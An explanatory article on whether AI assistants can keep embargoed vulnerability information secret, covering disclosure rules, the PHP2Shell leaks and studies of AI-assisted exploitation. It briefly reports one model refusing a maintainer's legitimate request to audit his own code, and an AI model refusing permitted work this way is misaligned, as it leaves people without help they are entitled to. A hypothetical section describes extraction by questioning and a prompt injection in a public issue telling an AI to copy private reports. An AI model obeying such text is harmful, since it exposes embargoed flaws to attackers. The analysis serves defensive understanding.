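# Can AI assistants be trusted to keep embargoed security information confidential?

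## What is a security embargo, and how do AI assistants come to hold embargoed information?

A security embargo is an agreed period during which people who know about a software flaw keep it secret while they prepare a fix. It is part of coordinated disclosure, the practice of first telling those who can fix a flaw, then telling the public on an agreed date. Early publicity tends to favour attackers, who can start work as soon as they learn of the flaw, whereas most users can do little until a fix exists.

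Security embargoes developed among people who used private mailing lists and bug trackers. AI models now do part of the work at every stage, from finding the flaw to drafting the announcement, and any model that does this work has access to the embargoed information. Embargo rules cover what people may share with other people, and most were written before an AI assistant could read a private tracker and post publicly within the same minute.

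Security embargoes cover information about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use. An exploit is working code, or a set of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability.

### One report, from finder to public

In a hypothetical case, a researcher finds a flaw in a parsing library, a piece of shared code that many programs use to read files of a certain format. The library doesn't check the length written in the file itself, so a false length makes it write past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker who builds such a file carefully can run code on the victim's computer. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the project. At this point, the researcher has almost all the information there is about the flaw, including where it is in the code and probably a small exploit that proves it exists, but nobody has written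 a fix or set a disclosure date.

The report goes to a coordinator, the person or team that handles it and decides who learns of it and when. Stanley (2023), who does this job for a large open-source project, described the intake process in a post to oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security. The project's tracker can switch entries between private and public. When a private report arrives, the coordinator calculates when the embargo will expire and adds a notice at the top of the entry with that date and a reminder not to share the contents. The project adopted a time limit on embargoes because some private reports had sat for years without a fix, and in some cases without anyone looking into them. The expiry date is also sensitive, since an attacker who knows it knows how long the flaw will stay open.

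The maintainers, the programmers who look after the code, then confirm the flaw and write a patch. The patch becomes a secret too, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can find the flaw and work out how to exploit it. That used to take skill and a few days. In *Policy and Disclosure*, written for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, Silvanovich (2026) now treats the time attackers need to do this as zero, and calls this a reasonable though imperfect model of how attackers behave with AI help.

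Most people get a parsing library not from its maintainers but from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, which build it into their operating systems. Each distributor has to prepare its own update, so many people may know about a flaw before it is made public. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that when PHP had to fix two critical flaws in October 2026, the fix had to pass through those three distributors and the official Docker images. The PHP team also worked with firewall vendors such as Cloudflare before release day.

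Linux distributors discuss embargoed reports on a private mailing list, linux-distros. The security project Openwall hosts the list and publishes its rules in *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. Members may share a report only with colleagues who need it to get the flaw fixed for their users or, in rare extreme cases, to protect the distributor's own essential systems. Nothing about the report may be "even hinted at" elsewhere, and members may not ship a fix early, even without explanation, because the fix would reveal the flaw. Anyone who leaks information must urgently tell the list and the person who found the flaw, investigate, and report how far the information spread.

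On the agreed day, the finder posts to oss-security with enough detail for people outside the private list to fix the flaw too. The flaw's existence, its location, the fix and the disclosure date all become public at once. The finder may withhold a separate exploit a little longer, but Openwall encourages finders to post it within 1 to 30 days.

People disagree about whether a flaw is still secret once its fix is public. On oss-security in 2022, the programmer Jason Donenfeld argued that it is not, because attackers read public code changes, and that delaying the announcement only helps marketing departments. Cascardo (2022), a member of linux-distros, answered that distributors cannot ship hundreds of fixes at short notice to disguise one of them, and that if they shipped a single unexplained fix, attackers would very likely see that it matters. Openwall's policy mostly treats a flaw as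 public once its fix is, with exceptions for some Linux kernel issues and for less serious ones in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data.

Embargoes differ on whether the existence of a flaw is secret. Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* provides for publishing the vendor, the product and the date of each report soon after sending it. The AI company Anthropic reveals less at first. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of flaws that its Claude models have found, but each entry starts as little more than a hash, a fingerprint that lets anyone check the details later but can't practicably be used to recover them. Once a maintainer has the report, the entry also shows the flaw's status, severity and date of discovery. The project's name and the type of bug appear only when the disclosure window closes. Saying "we have an open report on this product" would be routine at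 Project Zero but would breach the embargo on linux-distros.

### How long the secret has to last

The best-known embargo limit is 90 days, which is the vendor's deadline for producing a fix. Project Zero currently publishes the details on day 90, whether the vendor released a patch early or has released none. The linux-distros list allows 14 days for distributors to prepare updates, counted from the first message to the list even if no fix exists. In Stanley's project, an embargo can last about 90 days, and coordinators generally write to linux-distros no more than five business days before release.

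The long deadlines are about to shrink, and AI is the stated reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old norms assumed fixes at human speed and little chance that someone else would find the same flaw independently. The company no longer believes either assumption holds, and reports that independent rediscovery is rising. The detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

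| Rule | Limit in December 2026 | Announced change | If attackers already use the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| linux-distros (Openwall) | 14 days at most, under 7 preferred | none | no separate limit |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | for reports from 1 January 2027: 30 days for high and critical severity, 45 for the rest | 7 days |

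The deadlines in the table are less strict in practice. Anthropic may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it expects to negotiate separately over software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It also admits that it has not published some high- and critical-severity reports that have passed its 90-day deadline, and it is giving those maintainers another 30 days. Project Zero has granted five exceptions in twelve years.

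A shorter embargo leaves less time for a leak, but it also gives maintainers less time to write a fix by hand, which is a reason to ask an AI model for help.

### What the model has in front of it

An AI assistant is a language model with ordinary software around it. The model writes each answer from its context, which is all the text it is given for that answer, including instructions, documents, earlier messages and the question. Confidential text is not kept separate within the context. If the context includes a private report and a stranger's comment, the model can draw on both for any word it writes.

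An agent is a model that uses tools to do things such as read mail, search the web or change code. When the model writes a request to open a report, the surrounding software opens it and adds its text to the model's context. Any secret in the report is then in the same context that the agent uses to write its next public comment.

The model itself retains nothing between conversations, so many products add an assistant memory, which stores notes or records and brings them into later conversations. Unless a project runs a model on its own machines, it also relies on an inference provider, a company that runs the model on its computers and responds to requests. Each request sends the context to that company, including any private reports it contains.

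### Where AI enters the process

The most visible change is that AI models now find flaws themselves. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model not released to the public, to search their own software. After about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and some 50 partners had found more than ten thousand vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Anthropic also runs the model on open-source projects itself. One of six outside security firms then reproduces a finding, judges its severity and writes the report to the maintainer, though some findings go to maintainers without this check. The model therefore has the embargoed information first, and the maintainer may learn of the flaw weeks later or may not have been told yet.

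OpenAI's counterpart, Patch the Planet, began in June 2026 with the security firm Trail of Bits. It starts from the maintainers' needs and covers more of the process. Its first participants included curl, Python and the Go project. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects in the first week, with many more findings still in coordinated disclosure.

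Models also sort the findings. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a pipeline that takes old, public vulnerabilities, extracts the pattern behind each one and searches other code for similar flaws. Other agents judge the candidates, discard duplicates and likely false alarms, and pass the strongest evidence to human engineers, who check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. A flaw found this way has appeared in several model contexts before it reaches the project. Participating projects also get access to OpenAI's models and ready-made workflows for sorting reports and writing patches, so the flaw may well enter another context when it arrives there.

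The third way AI assistants come to hold embargoed information is by helping to write the fix. Anthropic attaches a candidate patch to its reports when its tools can produce one, and labels where the patch came from. Maintainers also use models themselves to write patches and advisories, which are notices to users about what was wrong and what to install. In April 2026, Stanley described both uses in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, along with what felt like an unending deluge of reports from researchers using AI.

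The coordinator does not approve of all this use. In a follow-up the next day, Stanley (2026) reported that developers were turning to public AI services to cope with the volume of embargoed reports, and that many relied on them so heavily that they resisted being told to stop. Stanley also reported that managing so many reports in private was causing more accidental embargo breaches. This is one coordinator's account and includes no counts, but the incentive to use AI to handle the volume is clear, and the number of reports has grown since.

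### How many secrets there are

Anthropic's ledger gives the best public view of the backlog, but people interpret it differently. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found 217 vulnerabilities marked as fixed, 4,866 more that maintainers had received, and 193 still waiting for Anthropic to report them. Anthropic's dashboard for the same date, 2 November 2026, shows 5,087 reported to 680 projects and 629 patched.

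Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two figures and found that they differ mostly because they define a fixed flaw differently. The lower figure counts ledger entries with the status "fixed", while the higher one counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. About 4,460 reported flaws therefore had no known patch in early November by Anthropic's count, and nearly 4,900 by VulnCheck's.

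Some of these are not real vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without outside review, often because maintainers had asked for everything, and warns that they may contain false positives. curl's experience suggests that the share of false positives can be high. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that of 34 published reports from Anthropic, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had nine left to assess. One heavily examined project is a poor basis for a general rate, and, as Cornelißen points out, VulnCheck sells its own vulnerability data. Still, 4,460 is too high a count of the genuine secrets maintainers hold.

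The ledger probably undercounts the flaws that AI has found and nobody has fixed. It leaves out whatever Glasswing partners find in their own products and patch quietly. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings as real, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest are duplicates, and others are real flaws that Anthropic has not had the capacity to report. Anthropic has nearly 38,000 candidate findings in total, most of which no outside firm has examined. These figures don't include OpenAI's findings.

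Some projects have responded by embargoing fewer flaws. Cornelißen notes that since 26 October 2026, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only as public issues. Severe flaws, for which secrecy matters most, remain under embargo.

### The parsing library again, with an assistant

In the parsing library example, the patch is ready, and the coordinator has written to linux-distros and set the release for 14 days later, the longest the list allows. The private tracker holds the report, the exploit file, the patch and the release date. The coordinator also has an AI assistant that can read the private tracker, read the project's public issues, search the web and post public comments. There is good reason to give it this access. The assistant has to see both the tracker and the public issues to notice when a new issue describes an embargoed flaw, and it saves the coordinator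 hours if it can answer ordinary issues by itself.

The secret can get out of this arrangement by five routes.

1. Wrong judgement. On day five an ordinary user posts that the library crashes on a damaged file. The assistant recognises the crash and replies, helpfully and correctly, that this is a known security problem and that a fix will come out on day 14. Nobody has attacked anything. A web search for the name of the faulty function would be a smaller mistake of the same kind, because it hands a clue to the search company.

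2. Extraction, which means getting a model to reveal confidential text by questioning it directly. A stranger asks in a public issue whether any security reports are open. When the assistant declines, the stranger claims to work for a distributor, or asks only which part of the library it would be wise to avoid this month.

3. Prompt injection: instructions placed in material the model reads, which it follows as if its user had given them. An attacker who knows nothing about the flaw files a public issue with a line in it telling any AI system to copy the newest private reports into a comment. The assistant opens the issue in the course of its normal work. The attacker never needs to hold a conversation with it.

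4. Memory. While helping with the patch, the assistant saves a note that the library does not check the length field. Two days later a contributor outside the embargo asks it to review an unrelated change. The system brings the note into the new conversation, and the assistant mentions the missing check.

5. The provider. Here the assistant can do everything right. Each time it reads the tracker entry, the report, the exploit and the date travel to the inference provider's computers. What happens next depends on whether the company stores the text, lets its staff read it, trains later models on it, or loses it to an intruder.

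## How have embargoes failed in the past?

People were breaking embargoes long before they had AI assistants, and their record is the fair standard for judging an assistant. That record can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because embargoes that hold go unreported, but it shows how secrets get out and how much information is revealed. The best-documented recent case is the PHP release of October 2026. The embargo on two critical flaws went ten weeks without a public leak, then broke three times in 17 hours.

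### Two flaws in PHP

PHP is a programming language that runs on web servers. About 70% of the websites whose server-side language is known use it, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). The two flaws are numbered CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the press calls the pair PHP2Shell.

The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains how the two flaws work. In the first, if a request reaches PHP's per-request memory limit at a particular moment, PHP can leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid, which corrupts memory. On one common type of server, an outside attacker can trigger this before any of the website's own code runs, and then run code of their choice. In the second, a fatal error leaves PHP pointing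 at memory that belonged to an earlier request, and a later request can then use that memory.

Traces of the first flaw had been public for years. In *php2shell*, Calif, the security firm that reported the flaw, describes a related memory-limit flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004 and a harmless-looking public bug report from 2020 about long variables that used up PHP's memory. In 2024 a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the present flaw while fixing something else. Nobody could show a way to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a drawback, such as breaking third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't choose a repair, so the fix stalled for months, a delay the Foundation calls a structural failure.

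Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of OpenAI's Patch the Planet. Other groups had already audited PHP thoroughly with AI, so Calif didn't expect to find anything critical. But it asked questions based on Esser's old findings, had a first result within days, and reported a working attack on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to reach it on 24 August. Calif was therefore never the only outside group that knew about the flaw it had reported.

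The number of people who knew then grew quickly. Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, told Barnes in an interview that the team had also helped to prepare fixes for old versions PHP no longer supports, and that OpenAI and Wiz had contacted large cloud hosts on its behalf. Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board, said close to 100 vendors were working to the embargo. They were due to release together on Thursday 22 October, 72 days after Calif's report.

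### A hint and one night's work

One of those vendors was Chainguard, a company that distributes patched software as container images (packages ready to run on a server). *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) sets out the timeline that the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, posted on LinkedIn. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night Chainguard used its own tooling and a frontier AI model, with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP, and found the same issue. It received the full details only the next day, when it confirmed that some of its findings matched the original report and then helped test the fixes.

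That hint alone would have broken the rules of linux-distros. It contained no technical information, but it told Chainguard which project to search and that a search was likely to succeed. PHP had been inspected for years, so a team that searched it for an evening and found nothing would normally have good reason to stop, but knowing that it contained a serious flaw would give them good reason to continue.

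It is hard to say how much the hint helped. The only account of that night is Lorenc's, and he later justified breaking the embargo by citing how easy the discovery was. Chainguard might have found the flaw without a hint, as OpenAI had in August. But Calif's surprise at finding something critical suggests that the earlier AI audits had missed it. Even if AI deserves little of the credit, a company outside the embargo went from hearing a remark about a product to finding the flaw in one night, six days before the planned release.

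### Three breaks in 17 hours

*A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) gives the Foundation's timeline of the public leak, which began on Tuesday 20 October. From about 15:00 UTC, people were sharing the two CVE identifiers online, along with the wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 instead of the real 9.2.

A post on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, drew the most attention. It said that the flaws affected every version since PHP 5 and could let an attacker take over a server, and it gave 22 October as the disclosure date. According to *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026), an advisory from the security vendor Threat Landscape, the poster cited a "reliable source". The post didn't explain how the flaws worked, but it contained far more information than the hint Chainguard had started from four days earlier.

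Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports an apology from the user, who had heard the news from a contact. The user said they didn't know of any embargo and wanted to alert others who follow PHP's releases. Someone in or near the group covered by the embargo had passed on the news, but word of the embargo didn't reach the user.

Later that day the security firm watchTowr, which had been keeping the embargo, publicly confirmed that the flaws were real and urged people to patch quickly. The warning was well meant and included no technical details, but by confirming an anonymous rumour it gave people more reason to search PHP for the flaws that night.

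The PHP team moved the release up a day, to 14:00 UTC on Wednesday 21 October. It didn't publish immediately because distributors were still packaging the fix, and many users would have had no easy way to install it. The team reserved the right to release the fix earlier if details became public or evidence of active exploitation appeared.

At around 20:00 UTC on Tuesday, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working against real targets, and copies spread after Calif deleted it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the Foundation's view that the video revealed further details and sped up other people's work on exploits. Calif had kept the secret for more than two months and had the most reason to want an orderly release, but the video gave away more than the forum post had.

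The third break was deliberate. Chainguard published images containing the fix at 07:41 UTC on Wednesday, six hours and 19 minutes before the scheduled release. An image holds a compiled program rather than source code, but Dusch told Barnes that people can now turn even a compiled program into an exploit much faster than before.

### Chainguard's reasons and the Foundation's reply

Lorenc apologised to the PHP maintainers for the added stress but defended the early release. He said that Chainguard had found the flaw and built an exploit with very little effort, that much about the coming fixes was already public, and that by Tuesday night several vendors under the same embargo had confirmed exploits in the wild. He argued that coordinated disclosure guidelines allow early release in that situation. He also said that Chainguard had made the images available to everyone, including non-customers,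 and had notified the group immediately.

Adermann, who wrote the Foundation's statement, replied that no vendor had confirmed any exploit. He said the reports in the group's Slack channel described people "probing, trying to exploit". He added that the group had reviewed the embargo repeatedly as news came in, and that Chainguard had acted without communicating with the PHP team. Barnes points out that neither man says exactly who was told, or when. Both accounts could be true if Lorenc informed other vendors after deciding but never contacted the PHP team.

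Barnes sides firmly with the Foundation. He argues that if probing were enough to end an embargo, no embargo would last, because someone is always probing. He also notes that the early release gained only about six hours and put distributors at a disadvantage when they had waited so that everyone could patch at the same time.

Lorenc's first reason is his strongest. If one company could find the flaw overnight, others could too, and an embargo doesn't protect anyone from attackers who already know about the flaw. But this was already true on Saturday 17 October, when Chainguard joined the group and helped to test the fixes. It's a good argument for the whole group agreeing to a shorter embargo, but a much weaker one for a single member leaving early, since that member's users got the fix first while the users of nearly 100 other vendors waited and attackers could study the patch.

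### Had attacks begun?

The strongest evidence for Lorenc's side appeared after the release. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that Amazon's honeypots, decoy servers that record attacks, had logged an attempt through a commercial anonymisation network on 17 October. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker got the information, or whether the attempt would have worked on a real system.

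Either a leak from inside the circle or independent discovery could explain that attempt. Chainguard had found the flaw the night before using a general-purpose model and a short prompt, and nothing suggests that attackers couldn't have done the same.

Two other honeypot operators recorded their first signs later. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports a first exploit-like request at 21:57 UTC on Tuesday, about two hours after Calif's video went up. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first related activity on its sensors to 08:36 UTC on Wednesday, 55 minutes after Chainguard's images appeared. The timing suggests a link to these releases, but it doesn't show that either one caused the activity.

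| Observer | Earliest sign (UTC) | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, via Riley | 17 October | someone attempted an exploit; nobody knows whether it could have worked |
| OffSeq | 20 October, 21:57 | someone sent a request shaped like an exploit to a decoy that attackers can't actually exploit |
| Cloudflare, via Riley | the 10 hours before disclosure | thousands of attempts |
| GreyNoise | 21 October, 08:36 | someone was scanning with a tool named after the flaw |
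| PHP Foundation, via Greig | up to the release | the security team had identified no functional exploit |

These observations are consistent, because the Foundation was looking for exploits that worked and the honeypot operators were counting attempts. Lorenc said that vendors had confirmed "exploits in the wild", a phrase people in the security industry use for both. The PHP team's condition for releasing early was evidence of active exploitation, which left it unclear how much probing would be enough. On the public evidence, somebody was trying to attack PHP before the release, but nobody has shown that they succeeded.

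Attempted attacks rose sharply once the details were out. Cloudflare's chief executive counted tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement and millions by the end of the day. Successful attacks took much longer to appear. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a real victim as of 26 October, and noted that the security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn an earlier statement linking PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency. By then a researcher at Perplexity had recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had configured to favour the attacker. GreyNoise first detected a successful attack on its own sensors on 28 October, a week after the release.

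The reported damage from the three breaks was less than many people feared, partly because the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. Dusch said that several of the exploits shared on social media worked only against a specially modified container. SC Media UK also reports that Trail of Bits had built an exploit that worked on standard production servers and kept it private. If the flaw had been simpler, or an equally skilled team had been less scrupulous, six hours could have allowed much more damage.

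### Older failures and their causes

Most of what went wrong with PHP had one of four causes: an insider passed information on, someone published by accident, outsiders worked the secret out, or a member released early on purpose. The first three also appear in well-known cases from before AI could do this work.

The clearest example of an insider leak came from Microsoft's partner programme. Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of vulnerabilities before the monthly patches, so that their products can block attacks from the first day. On 13 March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. Within days, exploit code appeared on a Chinese website. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, recognised the data packet in it as the one he had written for his confidential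 report. Microsoft said the code appeared to match information it had shared with MAPP partners. In May it expelled a Chinese firewall maker, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its non-disclosure agreement.

MAPP came under suspicion again in July 2025. Microsoft patched two flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing server, on 8 July, and later said that the first attempts to exploit them were on 7 July. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from MAPP had helped the attackers. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports, said that partners had received notice on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. The timing is consistent with a leak but doesn't prove one, because a researcher had demonstrated the attack at a hacking contest in May and others could have found the same flaws. In August, Microsoft stopped giving some Chinese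 partners sample exploit code in advance.

Investigators could trace the 2012 leak because the stolen material contained a recognisable packet. No comparable evidence is public for the SharePoint case or for the attempt that Amazon recorded against PHP. Without such evidence, investigators have to compare dates, which rarely show whether someone leaked a vulnerability or rediscovered it independently.

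SMBGhost, a flaw in the Windows file-sharing protocol, appears to have been disclosed by accident. On 10 March 2020, Cisco's Talos research group and the security company Fortinet published short descriptions of it alongside Microsoft's monthly patches, which didn't include a fix. The usual explanation is that Microsoft dropped the fix from the release late and the descriptions, already prepared, went out anyway. They named the protocol and the type of error, and linked the error to the handling of compressed data. Microsoft published a workaround the same day and a patch two days later. Like the release of Calif's video, this was routine publishing at the wrong time, and it didn't require anyone to misjudge whether the flaw was secret.

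The Spectre and Meltdown embargo shows how outsiders can work out a secret from public clues. The two flaws, in processors from several manufacturers, let one program read another's memory by exploiting instructions that the processor runs before knowing whether they are needed. Project Zero reported them to Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. Linux developers work in public, so they had to post the main defence against Meltdown before that date. Outsiders could see that the maintainers were accepting it unusually quickly, even though it was a large change to the core of the system and slowed many computers down.

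In late December an AMD engineer asked the Linux developers to exempt AMD's processors from the change. He explained that AMD's chips didn't allow speculative access to privileged memory, which came close to describing the attack. By the first days of January, bloggers and journalists were piecing the story together, and a researcher outside the embargo had reproduced the attack. Google published on 3 January, six days early, citing the public reports and growing speculation. The engineer's message was accurate and had a proper purpose, but it gave the secret away because readers could combine it with other information.

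Meltdown was also a case of rediscovery, since three teams had found and reported it independently without modern AI. By 2026, a search takes much less expertise and time. The Meltdown teams were specialists in processor security, and outsiders needed days to interpret the Linux changes, while Chainguard's account describes a search that took a basic prompt and one night.

An embargo's rules are least able to prevent deliberate early release, because a member who publishes early has already decided that the rules no longer apply. Lorenc believed that waiting had become more dangerous than publishing, and members of a large group will often disagree about that. A few weeks later, in November 2026, a blog post also went out about six hours before another embargo was due to end.

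### The arithmetic of many holders

A simple calculation shows why a circle of 100 is hard to keep closed. Suppose that each holder has a chance *p* of leaking during the embargo. The chance that one holder keeps the secret is 1 − *p*. If the holders act independently, the chance that all *n* of them keep it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each of 100 holders independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the information, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is 0.995^100, or about 61%, and the chance of a leak is about 39%. The 0.5% figure is illustrative, because nobody has measured the actual rate.

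| Number of holders | Leak chance if *p* = 0.1% | if *p* = 0.5% | if *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |

To keep the total risk of a leak among 100 holders below 5%, each holder would have to leak less than once in about 1,900 embargoes. That would be hard for a company where several people have access to the secret and it passes through a build system and a publishing calendar. A shorter embargo lowers the risk. If halving the period halves each holder's chance of leaking, *p*, from 0.5% to 0.25%, the chance of a leak among 100 holders falls from 39% to 22%.

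The calculation leaves out the chance that someone outside the embargo finds the flaw independently. If that chance is 10% during the embargo, the total chance of the secret getting out rises from 39%, for leaks by the holders alone, to about 45%. The 10% may well be too low for a flaw that a company can find overnight.

The weakest assumption is that holders leak independently, because they react to one another's disclosures. For example, watchTowr spoke up because the news was already out, and Lorenc gave the earlier leaks as one of his reasons for publishing. These reactions don't change the chance of a first leak, but they make a second and third more likely and can turn a vague rumour into a usable description.

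If each of the 100 holders gives an AI assistant access to the report, and each assistant independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak rises from 39% to 63%, the same as with 200 holders. But assistants built on the same model are likely to share weaknesses, so their failures wouldn't be independent. In the extreme case, where all 100 assistants fail together or not at all, they add only a single 0.5% chance of a leak, but that failure would expose the report at every holder at once.

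## How much has to leak before others can find the vulnerability?

An assistant can break an embargo without revealing an exploit. In the parsing library example, it might refuse to share the exploit file but advise a user to avoid files with unusual length fields until the next release. Anyone who reads that advice knows which code to search and what to look for, and an AI model can do the search for little money.

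### What a hint saves

The hint gave Chainguard both a place to search and a reason to keep going. An example with invented prices shows how each saves money. Suppose the library has 200 source files, having a model search one file costs $5, and a search of the right file finds the flaw half the time. Searching the whole library once then costs $1,000.

An attacker who has heard nothing doesn't know whether the library has a serious flaw. If one in 20 such libraries does, a full search succeeds 2.5% of the time, and the attacker spends about $40,000 for each flaw found. If the attacker knows that a serious flaw exists, a full search succeeds half the time and the expected cost falls to $2,000. If the attacker also knows which file contains the flaw, the cost falls to about $10. Most of the savings in this example come from learning that a flaw exists, which many people would consider harmless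 to reveal.

### The cohttp fix

Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, describes how little information a searcher may need to find a vulnerability. He maintains cohttp, a web library for the OCaml programming language. It had a path traversal flaw, which lets an outsider use a specially written web address to reach files the server isn't meant to share.

Madhavapeddy received the report privately in August 2026, through a Slack channel. The finder had used Anthropic's Claude Fable. Before studying the proposed fix, Madhavapeddy asked his own AI agent to look for problems of this kind in the affected code. Fable refused on security grounds, but the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws. His agent also wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute.

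He then posted the fix publicly, without drawing attention to it, so that other developers could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that matched the pattern of the flaw. He released the fixed version on 22 August.

Madhavapeddy concludes that automated watchers are monitoring public code. That is plausible, but he doesn't say how many encoded path traversal requests his site receives on an ordinary day. Scanners have tried this attack on web servers since at least 2001, when the Nimda worm used it to spread, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. A reviewer who had just read the fix could also have tried the flaw on his site. Logs from the preceding weeks would help distinguish these explanations.

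His own search is better evidence, although he gave the agent more than a rumour. He already had the report, so he could point the agent at the right code and name the type of problem. The result suggests that knowing the component and the type of problem is enough to find a simple flaw. Chainguard's overnight discovery in PHP started from little more than the product's name, so it is a closer example of a rumour being enough.

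The broader claim, that a rumour is enough, is the one that spread. Schneier (2026) repeated it in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* and quoted the programmer Simon Willison's view that discovery at this speed looks incompatible with existing embargo practice.

### Copy Fail and the quiet fix

A few months earlier, an outsider had ended a Linux embargo by reading a public fix. Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. When it became public in late April 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim saw that related code had similar problems. According to Help Net Security's *Dirty Frag*, he reported two further flaws privately on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the kernel's public networking mailing list.

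Linux developers commonly fix the code in the open without mentioning that the change matters for security, so the embargo covers only the significance of the fix. The secret was already hard to keep, because another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported one of the flaws nine hours after Kim did.

The public fix for that flaw is dated 5 May in a message from Kim that Jan Schaumann quoted on oss-security. Publication of the details was planned for 12 May. Kim gave them to linux-distros with an exploit on 7 May, and an outsider published a working exploit the same day.

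The outsider, who goes by SiCk, denied that anyone had leaked. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) reports having had no contact with anyone under the embargo and not knowing the planned date. Brad Spengler, a Linux security developer, had publicly said the fix was in the same class as Copy Fail. SiCk read the changed code, saw how an attacker could use the flaw, and built the exploit from that.

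Because one flaw had been discovered, Kim then published everything, with the distributors' agreement. This included the second flaw, which was still unpatched.

SiCk doesn't mention using AI, so the case shows what a skilled person can do with a public fix and a remark about its type. Sam James, a Gentoo Linux developer, replied that it reveals a lot about how quickly people now go from fixes to exploits. An assistant could make a remark like Spengler's by truthfully answering a user who asks whether a certain change is security-related.

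### Tests that vary the hint

An AI agent tested in 2024 relied heavily on descriptions of flaws to exploit them. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 on 15 publicly known flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them within five attempts when given their public descriptions, but only 7% (one flaw) without them.

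Without a description, the agent identified the right flaw in five of the 15 cases, but it could exploit only one of those five. The descriptions therefore helped it exploit flaws as well as find them. With a description, each successful exploit cost about $8.80. The sample was small, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

In a larger test from June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI systems 15 web applications containing 110 flaws, without the source code. In the first version, each system received only the application's address. The second version also identified the pages that had flaws, and the third added the type of each flaw. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its Codex software, solved 16.1% of the tasks with the address alone and 33.0% with both hints.

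Naming the vulnerable pages raised success rates by as much as 21.8 percentage points, because the systems failed mainly by never reaching those pages. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two steps from the starting page, but only 11% of those six steps away. A hint about the component therefore lets a model skip the search, which is the part of the work it does worst.

### Working back from a fix

Once the fix is visible, a searcher knows where the flaw is and can usually work out its type. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the fixes for 100 Linux kernel flaws and asked it to write programs that trigger them. It succeeded with 56. Attempts, including failed ones, took about 19 minutes and cost about $4 on average.

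Developers normally attach a short written explanation to each code change. When the researchers gave the agent only the code, it still triggered 39 of the flaws. With the explanations included, it succeeded on 46% of fixes when the explanation didn't mention a problem, 56% when it did, and 75% when it also gave the steps to trigger the problem, though this last group had only eight fixes. Discreet wording offers some protection, but the changed code reveals most of what an attacker needs.

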